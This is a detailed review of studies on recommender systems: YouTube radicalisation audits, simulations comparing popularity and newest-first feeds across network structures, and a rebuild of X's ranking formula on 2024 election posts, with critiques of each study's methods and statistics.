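Real users fall somewhere between the two rules. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site resembling YouTube and ran experiments with 8,883 people. In the main experiments, participants repeatedly chose among four recommended videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have by picking at random.

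Participants were also easy to steer. Some got lists with three videos from the same political side as the last video and one from the other, while the rest got two of each. If everyone had picked at random, the slanted lists would have raised the share of own-side videos by about 12 points. The actual rise was 12 points among conservatives and 6 among liberals. On ordinary political topics, then, users who blindly follow recommendations may be a better approximation than the model's choosers, who almost never depart from their preferences. This may be partly because participants often could not tell a video's slant from its thumbnail.

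Viewers of extremist channels are more selective about which recommendations they follow. Chen and colleagues found that 54% of the recommendations shown beside extremist videos led to other extremist or alternative videos, compared with 74% of the recommendations that people followed from those videos. An audit that follows recommendations at random would therefore understate how much of this content these viewers go on to watch.

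Haroon and colleagues cite the simulation and acknowledge that their accounts always followed recommendations, so their audit shows what would happen if users did the same. Some later audits have changed how the accounts respond to recommendations. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), a program predicts whether each video would interest the simulated user, and the account moves on fairly quickly from those that would not.

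Blind following is still suitable for auditing what a platform offers before it knows anything about a user. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) ran over 12,000 sessions in YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign, using accounts with no history that let autoplay choose. Far-left and far-right politicians were disproportionately visible among the political figures recommended. This finding concerns exposure and doesn't show how many French viewers would have watched the videos.

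### Bots that start as copies of real people

Horta Ribeiro and West later joined a team that tested the argument on YouTube itself. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used the viewing records of 125 people, most of them consumers of far-right videos, in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then replayed the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed fixed rules. One always picked the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked a random suggestion from the sidebar, and one picked a random suggestion from the homepage.

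On average, the rule-following bots watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot replaying the real person. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. It did not grow or shrink over the 60 videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's viewing record, and within about 30 videos their sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's. The homepage took longer to adjust, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 videos.

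This supports the simulation's conclusion that preferences matter more than recommendations for extreme viewing, but it does not confirm its account of blind following. Blind followers in the model drift towards the extremes, whereas these bots followed YouTube's suggestions for 60 videos and showed no such trend. The two results may still be compatible, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues averaged a score on which left-wing and right-wing channels have opposite signs, so drifts towards both ends would cancel out. An average can also hide a small change in the tail, as in the audit by Haroon and colleagues, where the average slant of the videos barely changed while the share from problematic channels doubled.

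The comparison also has no condition without a recommender. The real people chose their videos while using YouTube, so its recommendations had already helped shape the viewing history that the first bot replayed. The experiment compares a person's usual mix of searching, subscribing and clicking with following recommendations alone. It covers only desktop viewing, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

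### Where the taste comes from

Because preferences are fixed, a simulated centrist who watches 20 Far Right videos in a row has the same low interest in the next one as in the first. The model cannot show whether exposure creates a taste for extreme content, which is what many people mean when they worry about radicalisation. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a possible next step is to use models in which the recommender shapes preferences. The bots have the same limitation because they replay records and cannot react to what they are shown.

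Liu and colleagues did measure attitudes, and found that slanted recommendations had almost no detectable effect on opinions about gun control or the minimum wage. The largest shift was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, among moderates who had started with a conservative video in one of the experiments. But the average session lasted 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from months of viewing or among small groups of susceptible people.

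The evidence over longer periods is mainly correlational. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation*, surveyed Americans twice, a year apart, about their willingness to support illegal or violent action for their views, and collected their YouTube histories for the year between. The 52 people who became markedly more extreme watched videos with 13% more grievance language and 7% more angry language than the 286 whose views stayed about the same. If the videos changed these people, a fixed-preference model leaves out the feed's most important effect. But people who are growing angrier may also seek out angrier videos, and the 52 saw less of both kinds of language over the year.

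## Popularity ranking against newest-first on different network structures

In the YouTube simulation, how well a recommender performed depended on how users picked videos. Two studies from 2026 keep the users the same and change the network, comparing a newest-first feed with one that ranks posts by popularity. Their conclusions seem to conflict. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues conclude that the ranking rule determines how visibility is distributed, while the network only strengthens or weakens the effect. In *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues conclude that the platform's structure determines whether the ranking rule matters.

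### Seven feeds and users without tastes

Rossetti, Stella and colleagues (2024) introduced the YSocial simulator in *Y Social* as a "digital twin" of a social media platform. Morini and colleagues gave their 1,000 users fixed probabilities in place of a language model. In each hourly round, the program activates some users, following a daily rhythm fitted to data from Bluesky. An active user has a 30% chance of publishing a post, a 50% chance of commenting on one, and a 20% chance of reacting to or sharing one. To comment, react or share, the user picks a post at random from a feed of ten. Posts can appear in feeds for 72 hours, and a run lasts 60 days.

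This is an extreme form of the fixed-preference assumption, because every post in a feed has the same one-in-ten chance regardless of who wrote it or who sees it. No post is better than any other, so any inequality must come from the feed policy, the network or chance.

Four of the seven feeds choose from all recent posts on the platform:

- Newest-first sorts them by time.
- Popularity sorts them by number of reactions, counting likes and dislikes alike, and puts the newer post first when there is a tie.
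- User-based collaborative filtering recommends posts liked by users with similar histories of likes.
- Item-based collaborative filtering recommends posts that share many likers with posts the user has liked.

The other three give priority to accounts the user follows. Two of them fill 60% of the feed from those accounts and 40% from the whole platform; one sorts both parts by time and the other by popularity. The third, a weighted ranker, scores posts on recency, follow links, past interactions, shared topics and the behaviour of similar users.

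Morini and colleagues ran each feed ten times on each of two networks, both averaging about 20 connections per user. The scale-free network has hubs because it grows one user at a time and new users tend to connect to those who already have many connections. The random network links each pair of users with probability 2%, so most users have close to 20 connections and there are no large hubs.

The study measures inequality with the Gini coefficient of how often feeds show each post or each creator's posts. It also measures coverage, the share of available posts that the feed shows to at least one user.

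| Feed | Gini, posts | Coverage, posts | Gini, creators (scale-free) | Gini, creators (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest-first | 0.68 | 38.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Popularity | 0.99 | 1.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| User-based filtering | 0.19 | 99.7% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Item-based filtering | 0.19 | 99.7% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Follow-first, by time | 0.57 | 93.2% | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Follow-first, by popularity | 0.84 | 74.5% | 0.72 | 0.43 |
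| Weighted ranker | 0.46 | 97.8% | 0.42 | 0.26 |

The two columns on posts are for the scale-free network. For the first four feeds, the random network gives almost the same figures.

The Gini coefficient partly reflects coverage. If a feed showed a fraction c of posts equally often and hid all the others, its Gini coefficient would be 1 − c. That formula gives 0.62 for newest-first and 0.98 for popularity, close to the actual values, so the inequality under both feeds comes mostly from posts that nobody sees. Newest-first hides posts because, at busy hours, new posts push slightly older ones off the ten-post list before anyone has looked. By contrast, the follow-first feeds show 93% of posts to someone when sorted by time, so nearly all of their Gini coefficient of 0.57 comes from showing some posts much more often than others.

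### How random reactions produce runaway winners

Popularity ranking can produce a Gini coefficient of 0.99 even when users pick at random. At the start of a run, no post has any reactions, so the tie-break shows everyone the ten newest posts. A few of these happen to get a reaction, and in the next round they outrank every post without one, including all the new ones. Once ten posts have at least one reaction each, they fill the list, and new posts can't get reactions because users never see them.

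The ten winning posts stay until they expire. When one expires, the newest post at the time takes its slot. If that post gets a reaction quickly, it keeps the slot for the rest of its 72 hours. Otherwise, an even newer post replaces it. This fits the pattern Morini and colleagues found, in which most of the posts that appeared at all were shown ten times or fewer, while a small group were shown between 850 and 1,050 times.

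*Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) analyses a related case mathematically. Its users choose only by position, picking the top item with probability p₁ and the second with a smaller probability p₂, and the ranking counts past picks. The leader's advantage goes up and down at random but tends to grow, so the order eventually freezes. Under these rules, the chance that a new leader is ever overtaken by the second item works out at

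(p₂ / p₁)²

If users pick the top item twice as often as the second, this is 1 in 4. In YSocial, position within the list makes no difference, but a post outside the list has no chance of being picked. That corresponds to p₂ = 0, so a post with a secure place on the list cannot lose it to one outside.

This can happen to better posts too. *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020) found that the first few votes can lock a worse answer into the top position when people tend to pick the first answer regardless of quality. In an experiment with real people, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) found that ranking songs by downloads made success more unequal and less predictable than ranking them at random, as Chan, Choi and colleagues note in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025).

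Morini and colleagues measure the feedback directly with a measure they call popularity reinforcement. For each post age, they compute the rank correlation between the number of reactions a post has received so far and the number of times feeds show it afterwards. Under popularity ranking, the correlation is 0.98 by hour 10 and close to 1 from about hour 20. In the follow-first version, it levels off at about 0.5. Under user-based filtering, it stays below 0.02. Under newest-first, the correlation has no meaningful value after the first two hours, because feeds never show older posts again.

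Some of the 0.98 correlation is built in, because popularity ranking uses the reaction count as its score. About 98% of posts are also never shown, so they have no early reactions and no later showings. The correlation probably reflects mainly the gap between these posts and the few on the list. The follow-first value of 0.5 is more interesting, since it shows that a second route into feeds weakens the loop by about half.

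### Why collaborative filtering looks so egalitarian

Fleder and Hosanagar's basic collaborative filter made sales more concentrated, but in YSocial both filters cut the Gini coefficient from 0.68 to 0.19. The results differ because the filters learn from different data. Fleder and Hosanagar's consumers had tastes, and their products stayed on sale for the whole run, so purchases piled up on certain products and the filter reproduced that pattern. YSocial's users like posts at random, and every post disappears after three days. Two users count as similar only because they happened to like the same posts, so the filter recommends more or less arbitrary selections to different people, and together these selections cover nearly every post on the platform.

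The high coverage also depends partly on how the feeds fill spare slots. Every post starts with no likes, so for 99.7% of posts to appear somewhere, the feeds must have shown nearly all of them before they had any likes. The filters break ties by recency, which may be how these posts get in. A platform that filled spare slots with popular posts could get a very different result.

Morini and colleagues say the result should not be taken as evidence that the filters on real platforms are free of popularity bias. They cite studies in which the same two kinds of filter amplified popularity after training on records where, as on real platforms, a few items had most of the activity.

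### What hubs add

Swapping the scale-free network for the random one makes almost no difference to the first four feeds in the table, as expected, since they ignore follow links. But when feeds prioritize followed accounts and rank by popularity, the Gini coefficient for creators drops from 0.72 on the scale-free network, which has hubs, to 0.43 on the random one.

A new post from a creator with 200 followers is more likely to get an early reaction than one from a creator with 15, because it can compete for a place in more feeds. Every feed uses the same reaction count, so one follower's reaction moves the post up for the other 199, and also in the 40% of each feed that comes from the whole platform. On the scale-free network, when the follow-first feed switched from newest-first to popularity ranking, the best-connected creators gained about 10,000 showings each, while those with fewer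 than 30 connections gained almost nothing.

The two popularity feeds have almost the same Gini coefficient for creators, 0.73 and 0.72, but they favor different creators. When the feed draws on the whole platform, the most attention goes to creators who were lucky with their timing, and half of all creators are never shown to anyone. When it puts followed accounts first, every creator is shown to someone, but most of the attention goes to those who were already well connected.

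### Four platform structures

Saeed and colleagues instead ask whether the feed helps good posts spread. Each post has a quality score drawn uniformly from −1 (misleading) to +1 (informative), and each simulated user has a fixed minimum standard drawn from the same range.

At each step, the program activates one user at random. With probability 0.45 she publishes a post. If she doesn't, then with probability 0.25 she looks for something to reshare. She picks at random from the posts whose quality is above her standard and which have enough general appeal for her. Her feed holds ten posts. Newest-first keeps the latest arrivals, and the popularity rule, which the study calls "Hot", keeps the posts with the most reshares.

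There are four structures, each named after a platform:

- On the Reddit-like structure, users post into 100 communities and see only what is in the communities they belong to.
- The Facebook-like structure combines friends, groups and pages.
- On the Twitter-like structure, posts go to the author's followers. The network is a sample of real Twitter follow links, with about 228 per user.
- On the TikTok-like structure, every post goes to everyone.

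Saeed and colleagues used an engineering theory that ranks systems by flexibility to predict that the choice of feed would matter least on the Reddit-like structure and most on the TikTok-like one. They ran all eight combinations of structure and feed for 10,000 activations with ten random seeds each. The table gives the newest-first result, then the popularity result. Mean quality is weighted by views, so a post with 100 viewers counts 100 times.

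| Structure | Posts seen by anyone | Viewers per seen post | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.8%, 0.8% | 1.4, 1.4 | 0.364, 0.364 |
| Facebook-like | 8.8%, 5.0% | 38, 115 | 0.409, 0.481 |
| Twitter-like | 7.5%, 3.5% | 43, 180 | 0.423, 0.482 |
| TikTok-like | 16.9%, 0.2% | 13, 5,807 | 0.382, 0.032 |

On the TikTok-like structure, popularity ranking favoured neither good nor bad posts. Mean quality averaged 0.032 across the ten seeds, close to the average of zero for all posts. It ranged from −0.243 to +0.439 between seeds, whereas under newest-first the highest and lowest seeds were only 0.083 apart. Nearly all the most popular posts came from the first few steps of the run. At 0.45 posts per activation, there are ten posts, enough to fill every feed, after about 22 of the 10,000 activations. Only 0.2% of posts were ever seen, which is about nine per run, or roughly one feed's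 worth. The average quality of ten randomly chosen posts has a standard deviation of 0.577 / √10 ≈ 0.18, so chance alone would produce a wide spread between seeds.

This is the same lock-in as in YSocial, except that here posts never expire, so the first winners keep their places to the end.

On the two middle structures, Saeed and colleagues attribute the gain in quality to chains of resharing. A post of quality q meets a random user's standard with probability (q + 1) / 2. Posts that have met one user's standard have an average quality of 1/3, and those that have met two users' standards average 1/2. On the Twitter-like structure, a reshare takes a post to people who did not have it yet, and its reshare count lets it displace posts with no reshares. Popularity ranking therefore favours posts that have already met somebody's standard. On the TikTok-like structure, every post has already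 gone to everyone, so a reshare brings nobody anything new, and a post that misses its place at the start is never judged against anyone's standard.

The improvement in the table may come from a few good posts with very many viewers. In the researchers' regression, which accounts for repeated viewings of the same message, popularity ranking makes no difference to quality on the Facebook-like structure and lowers it slightly, by 0.04, on the Twitter-like one.

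### What the study counts as seen

According to the last row, only 16.9% of posts on the TikTok-like structure reached any feed under newest-first. This is puzzling because that structure sends every post to all 10,000 users. The most likely explanation is that the program recorded views only for posts that someone later reshared. The study's own checks support this, since only 144 of the roughly 19,600 posts counted as seen had no reshares.

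If so, the newest-first quality figures are too high because they leave out the posts that nobody wanted to reshare, which tend to be worse. As shown above, posts that one user has agreed to reshare should have an average quality of about 1/3, or somewhat more if she had several to choose from. All four newest-first results, from 0.364 to 0.423, are close to that. A newest-first feed on the TikTok-like structure would consist mostly of fresh posts, with an average quality of zero, plus some reshares, so its true average would be only a little above zero.

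Most of the fall from 0.382 to 0.032 would then come from the counting. Under popularity ranking the same few posts stay in view for the whole run, and nearly all of them get reshared at some point, so the count leaves out very little. This problem affects the claim that popularity ranking destroys 92% of the quality of what people see, but not the lock-in or the large differences between seeds.

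### Why the Reddit-like structure showed no effect

Saeed and colleagues conclude that on platforms like Reddit "the recommendation algorithm has no effect at all". Their results for the popularity-ranked and newest-first feeds are identical to the last reported digit, and every statistical test of the difference gives p = 1.000. Such exact agreement would be very unlikely if both ranking rules were having an effect.

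Judging by the set-up, the two algorithms probably had almost nothing to rank on the community structure. It has only 2,000 membership links for 10,000 users, so at least 8,000 users belong to no community and have nothing to read. The average community has 20 members. Each user is active about once per run, so those 20 members publish about nine posts between them, and a feed holds ten. If some users belong to several communities, there are fewer members in total, but each still has about the same number of posts waiting. According to the published pseudocode, users choose at random among the acceptable posts in their feed, so the order makes no difference, and the ranking rule can matter only when there are more posts than the feed can hold. On the Twitter-like structure, the average user receives about 100 posts over the run.

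The data are also sparse, since the 0.8% of posts that anyone saw amounts to about 36 per run, typically with one viewer each.

The result shows that ranking doesn't matter when everything fits on the screen. It provides little evidence about whether dividing a platform into communities protects it from the effects of popularity ranking. A busier version might even show that it doesn't. All members of a community draw on the same list of posts, so a large community resembles a small copy of the TikTok-like structure, and the first ten posts could keep everyone else's from being seen. Running the model for longer, with several communities per user, would test this.

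Reddit also differs from the model in that one of its default feeds, r/popular, collects posts from nearly all communities, so posts are not confined to the community where they started. Chan and colleagues recorded the top 100 posts in that feed every two minutes for 11 months. Posts higher up received comments faster, and the rate dropped sharply below rank 80. This correlation may arise partly because posts that attract comments also rise, but it doesn't support the idea that ranking is irrelevant on Reddit.

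Reddit also takes age into account. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) uses a score adapted from Reddit's ranking formula. For posts with more upvotes than downvotes, it is

log₁₀(net votes) + posting time in seconds / 800

A post published 800 seconds after another needs only a tenth as many votes to rank equally. No post can stay on top for long under this rule, but one can under the simulation's "Hot" rule, which only counts reshares. Chan and colleagues found that posts stayed in the top 100 for an average of about six hours.

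### How the two studies fit together

The studies use similar words for different things. Morini and colleagues' two networks differ in how evenly links are distributed among users, while Saeed and colleagues' four structures differ in which posts can reach a user's feed. Morini and colleagues also vary which posts can reach a feed, but as part of the feed policy. Some of their feeds choose from the whole platform, and others put followed accounts first.

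YSocial's platform-wide popularity ranking corresponds to the TikTok-like structure, and its follow-first version roughly to the Twitter-like one. Matched this way, the two studies' results agree. When feeds could show any post on the platform, switching from newest-first to popularity cut the share of posts shown from 38.4% to 1.8% in one study and from 16.9% to 0.2% in the other. When follow links limited the choice, the cuts were much smaller, from 93.2% to 74.5% and from 7.5% to 3.5%. Only the direction and rough size of these changes are comparable, because the studies count posts differently.

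In both studies' models, therefore, a popularity feed most narrows what people see when everyone's feed draws on one shared pool. How evenly the links are distributed matters less, and mainly affects which creators benefit. Each study compares only a few simple ranking rules, so neither shows that structure matters more than the algorithm in general.

They also don't show how much of the lock-in would remain under a better popularity rule. In *The long-term impact of ranking algorithms in growing networks* (2018), correcting popularity scores for age helped good items become popular and spread popularity more evenly. When users were very reluctant to look beyond the top of the list, even a random ranking matched popularity to quality better than an uncorrected popularity ranking. YSocial's 72-hour limit is a crude correction of this kind. It regularly replaces the top posts, but 98% of posts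 still go unseen.

### Can a popularity rule stand for TikTok?

The TikTok-like structure gives every user access to the same posts, which is a reasonable simplification of TikTok. The popularity rule ranks those posts identically for everyone, which TikTok doesn't do. TikTok says its recommender predicts how likely each user is to interact with each video, partly from what people with similar histories have watched, and then replaces some of the top videos if they are too similar. Among the feeds in YSocial, collaborative filtering most resembles TikTok's recommender, and it had the opposite effect to popularity ranking.

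Real TikTok users are far from seeing a single shared list. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed the viewing histories of 347 people, who had watched 4.9 million different videos a total of 9.2 million times, an average of fewer than two views per video. In the simulation, by contrast, thousands of users saw the same nine or so posts.

A large part of each TikTok feed is tailored to the user, though estimates of how much vary. Vombatkere and colleagues attribute 30% to 50% of a user's first thousand videos to the user's interests. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, videos that matched the interests of automated accounts quickly rose to about 70% of the feed, but these accounts liked and bookmarked every matching video, which few people would do. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*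 (2025) warns that audits of TikTok are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date.

Popularity may still influence the rest of the feed, and a personalised recommender could produce runaway winners within groups of people with similar tastes. Neither simulation tests this, because one has no personalised feed and the other has no user tastes for a feed to learn. The closest real counterpart to the popularity condition is the option TikTok introduced for users in Europe to turn personalisation off. According to TikTok's *An update on fulfilling our commitments under the Digital Services Act* (2023), people who do this get videos that are popular where they live and around the world. If the simulated lock-in happens on TikTok, it should be easiest to find in that feed, by checking whether accounts in the same country see mostly the same videos.

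## X's published ranking formula rebuilt on 2024 election posts

The popularity rules in those two studies count the reactions a post already has. X's main feed, For You, instead ranks posts by the reactions it predicts, and X has published the formula that combines those predictions into a single score. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) rebuilds that formula using posts from the 2024 US election. Li and Gao argue the formula helps posts that link to unreliable sources, because it lets quick reactions such as likes make up for a lack of replies, and they test several replacements. Their rebuilt formula is closer to a working platform's than the feed policies in the earlier simulations are, but their simulated platform is much simpler than the ones in those simulations.

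### From 1,500 candidates to one score

Twitter released much of its recommender's code in March 2023. According to Twitter, each time someone opened the feed, the system picked about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts, with about half coming from accounts the user followed. A neural network then predicted ten probabilities for each candidate, such as the chance that the user would like or reply to it. The system combined the probabilities into a score, sorted the candidates by score, and applied filters to keep the feed balanced and varied.

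The score is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one type of reaction, and each w is the weight Twitter gave that reaction. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. Negative feedback, such as marking a post "not interested", also had a large weight.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained that Twitter stored the weights separately from the code because it adjusted them often. Twitter had already changed the published list of weights once by the time he wrote.

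### How likes can make up for replies

Suppose the model predicts no retweets or quotes for either of two posts:

| | Chance of a reply | Chance of a like | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 8% | 10% | 13.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 1.13 |
| Post B | 5% | 91% | 13.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 1.13 |

Post B is 3 percentage points less likely to get a reply, but it is also 81 points more likely to get a like, which offsets the difference. The exchange rate is 13.5 / 0.5 = 27 likes per reply, however few replies the model predicts. Li and Gao call this property engagement fungibility. They prove that any rule with fixed exchange rates ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum, so trying different weights covers every rule of this type.

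Likes can add at most 0.5 points to a post's score, even if every user is certain to like it. A 3.7% chance of a reply adds the same amount.

X has since changed both the predictions and the weights. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined a 2025 release in which a model predicts 15 reactions. The code contains 30 weights, but all default to zero, and X sets the actual values elsewhere. X released a rewritten recommender in January 2026, and Elon Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). In August X published new weights. According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the new model makes about sixty predictions for each post, and X still multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. The weight of a reply fell to 5.0, so ten likes now count as much as one reply. With the new weights, Post A would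 score 0.45 and Post B about 0.71.

### The simulator

Li and Gao used 40.3 million posts written by 4.3 million authors between May and November 2024. The posts came from a University of Southern California dataset of posts containing election-related keywords. They labelled a post low-credibility if it linked to a site on Iffy+, a list of sites known for misinformation, and high-credibility if it linked to a mainstream outlet on a list compiled by hand. The labels therefore describe the linked source rather than the accuracy of the post itself. Only 2.2% of posts got either label.

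Twitter had not released its trained model, so Li and Gao trained a smaller one with the same architecture on about a million posts. Their model uses 18 features of the post, its author and the time of day to predict replies, retweets, likes and quotes. The published weights had no entry for quotes, so Li and Gao set that weight to 2.0. They also sampled 50,000 users from the authors in the corpus, whose follower counts and other features never change.

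For each post, the simulation then works as follows:

1. The scoring rule combines the four predictions into a score S.
2. The post receives an exposure of E = 100.9 × S / (median score), up to a maximum of 50,000.
3. A schedule spreads this exposure over 24 hours, with most of it early on and more at busy times of day.
4. With probability 0.216 the post is "active". Otherwise it gets no reactions at all.
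5. An active post gets E × p reactions of each type on average. The computer draws the actual number from a negative binomial distribution, which allows for many low counts and a few very high ones.

For example, a post with twice the median score gets about 202 exposures. If its predicted chance of a reply is 10% per exposure, it averages about 20 replies when active. The standard deviation is about 36, so many such posts get only a handful of replies while a few get over a hundred.

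Three numbers in this model are calibrated to the data. The first, 0.216, is the share of posts with at least one reply. Li and Gao chose the second, 100.9, to match the average number of replies those posts received. The third, 0.318, controls how uneven the reply counts are. They estimated it from the variance of those counts after dropping the highest 5%. Without that step, a few posts with very many replies would have dominated the estimate.

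Li and Gao calibrated the model once, under the 2023 formula, and kept the same numbers for every other scoring rule. They also kept each post's predicted probabilities the same, which is how the model holds users' preferences fixed.

### Checking the model against X

Li and Gao first compared average engagement in the simulation with the real data.

| Measure | X | Simulation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
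| Replies to the original post | 8.20 | 8.88 | 0.67 |
| Total engagement | 17.89 | 15.98 | 0.39 |
| Replies as a share of engagement | 9.7% | 9.9% | 0.60 |
| Hours until replies peak | 1.66 | 1.51 | 0.13 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, which the researchers present as validation. But calibration had already largely fixed the first row. Posts with any replies averaged about 38 replies, and 0.216 × 38 = 8.2. The researchers also judged four versions of the engagement model by how well they reproduced the distributions of replies and of the reply share, so the third row isn't an independent test either. Total engagement and the timing of replies are better tests, although total engagement includes replies.

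A non-significant result also doesn't show that two averages match. It shows only that the data are consistent with no difference, and noisy data are consistent with large differences too. For replies, the test statistic implies a standard error of about 1.6, so the simulated average could be anywhere from 2.4 replies too low to 3.8 too high, and the error could be over 40% of the real average. A smaller sample would have made the test even easier to pass. To show a match, the researchers would need to name the largest error they could accept, say 10%, and show that the whole range falls within it. The reply count would fail that test. The reply share does much better, since its range is only about one percentage point either way.

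For the second check, Li and Gao compared simulated exposure with X's own impression counts for 18,884 labelled original posts that they had held out.

| Measure | Impressions on X | Simulated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Low-credibility posts' share | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Gap in shares (low minus high) | −58.8 points | −55.9 points |
| Average low-credibility post relative to average high-credibility post | 0.334 | 0.372 |
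| Gini coefficient across posts | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Share going to the top 10% of posts | 98.1% | 82.5% |

This is a stronger check because the three calibrated numbers barely affect it. Multiplying every post's exposure by 100.9 leaves the shares unchanged, and the other two numbers affect only reactions. The first two rows report the same result, since the two shares add up to 100%. The match on the gap isn't trivial, because the figures imply that about 44% of the posts were low-credibility, and equal exposure for every post would have produced a gap of only about −13 points.

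The Gini coefficients understate the difference between the real and simulated distributions of impressions. On X, the bottom 90% of posts received 1.9% of all impressions, compared with 17.5% in the simulation.

The check also doesn't show that the 2023 formula produced the impressions. The ranker learned from reactions to posts on X, and posts that X showed to more people had more chances to get reactions. Its predictions would therefore tend to follow impressions under many different formulas. X's 2026 weights put the posts in almost the same order as the 2023 weights did, so they would probably have passed the check too. The impressions come from one version of the feed, so they can't show how exposure would change under another.

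### Changing the scoring rule

Li and Gao treat likes and retweets as fast reactions, which take one click, and replies and quotes as slow ones, which take some thought. They had reason to expect the distinction to matter because, among real posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of replies, retweets and quotes combined on low-credibility posts and 46% on high-credibility ones.

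They tested three rules that make fast reactions count for less when the model predicts few slow ones. The most effective, which they call the reflective-threshold gate, multiplies the ordinary score by

1 / (1 + e^(−(S_slow − θ) / 0.5))

where S_slow is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, and θ is a threshold, set to 1 in the main test. A post exactly at the threshold keeps half its score. Posts A and B, which tied at 1.13, have slow scores of 1.08 and 0.675. Post A keeps 54% of its score and ends up with 0.61, while Post B keeps 34% and ends up with 0.39.

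The main test used 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts. For each rule, the researchers subtracted the average exposure of the high-credibility posts from that of the low-credibility posts, then compared the difference with the one under the 2023 formula. They did the same for cascade size, a measure of how much engagement a post sets off.

| Rule | Formula | Change in exposure gap | Change in cascade-size gap |
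|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold gate | As above | −37.8 | −8.6 |
| Multiplicative | S_slow × (1 + S_fast) | −16.1 | −3.8 |
| Ratio correction | S / (1 + S_fast / S_slow), with a small constant added to S_slow | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| Reply weight halved | Weighted sum | +1.5 | +0.5 |

Li and Gao say the negative changes narrow the gap, which is confusing because low-credibility posts already had less exposure than high-credibility ones. A rule that "narrows" the gap in this sense puts low-credibility posts further behind, and one that "widens" it helps them catch up.

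Changing the weights did much less to reduce the gap. Of 2,083 combinations of weights, 74.3% widened it, and only 1% achieved at least half of the gate's reduction. The best combination achieved 74.6% of the gate's reduction, but it ranked posts on predicted quotes alone. Combinations that kept posts close to their original order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95, achieved at most 24.3%.

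X's 2026 weights for the four reactions changed the gap by +0.8 (standard error 0.71), which is too small to distinguish from no change. The new weights helped Post B in the example above, but they barely changed the order of the real posts (rank correlation with the old order was 0.995). This makes sense if posts with many predicted replies usually also have many predicted likes, because few posts would then be like Post B.

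### What produces the gate's effect

Li and Gao attribute the gate's effect to likes and retweets no longer making up for missing replies. If that were the main reason, giving likes and retweets a weight of zero should work about as well, because it would also stop them from making up for missing replies. But this achieved only 6.9% of the gate's reduction.

Among posts matched on total engagement, the ranker's predicted likes and retweets add about 0.57 points to the average low-credibility score and 0.54 to the average high-credibility score. Predicted replies and quotes add about 3.4 points to the low-credibility average and 4.0 to the high-credibility average. Under the 2023 formula, low-credibility posts therefore lose about 0.6 points relative to high-credibility posts on replies and quotes, and gain back only 0.03 on likes and retweets.

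The gate seems to work mostly by widening existing differences between posts. A post with a slow score of 0.5 keeps 27% of its total score, while one with a slow score of 3 keeps 98%. Low-credibility posts have lower slow scores on average, so they lose more. A test that Li and Gao ran for another purpose supports this interpretation. It used a placebo gate with the same curve but a threshold based on predicted likes and retweets. The placebo narrowed the gap by 12.1 less than the real gate did. Compared with the main result of −37.8, that is still about two thirds of the effect.

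Exposure in this model depends on scores, so stretching the scores can change how much exposure each post gets even if the ranking stays the same. The researchers object that how far a post falls in the ranking depends on its mix of fast and slow reactions, and hardly at all on its total number of slow reactions. That may be true of the ranking, but it does not rule out a change in exposure.

The size of the −37.8 is also hard to interpret because total exposure isn't fixed. Each score is divided by the median score, and the gate cuts the median post's score by more than half. Posts near the top keep almost all of their score, so their exposure more than doubles. If low-credibility posts average 80 exposures and high-credibility posts 100, doubling both moves the gap from −20 to −40 without changing either group's share. Li and Gao recognise the problem at higher thresholds, where one setting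 gives a change of −2,189.

They therefore also report results with total exposure held constant, which are much easier to interpret. At θ = 1, the gate reduces low-credibility posts' share of exposure by 5.0% and raises high-credibility posts' share by 3.9%. These changes imply that low-credibility posts fall from about 44% of labelled exposure to about 42%. At θ = 2, the gate reduces their share by 8.1%.

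### Posts without readers

Li and Gao got identical results with 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 simulated users. They list this among their robustness checks, but it follows from how the simulator works. Their published algorithm samples the users in its first step and doesn't use them again. The ranker uses features of the post and its author but none of the reader, so each post gets the same score for every user. The simulated users don't have feeds, follow anyone or choose between posts.

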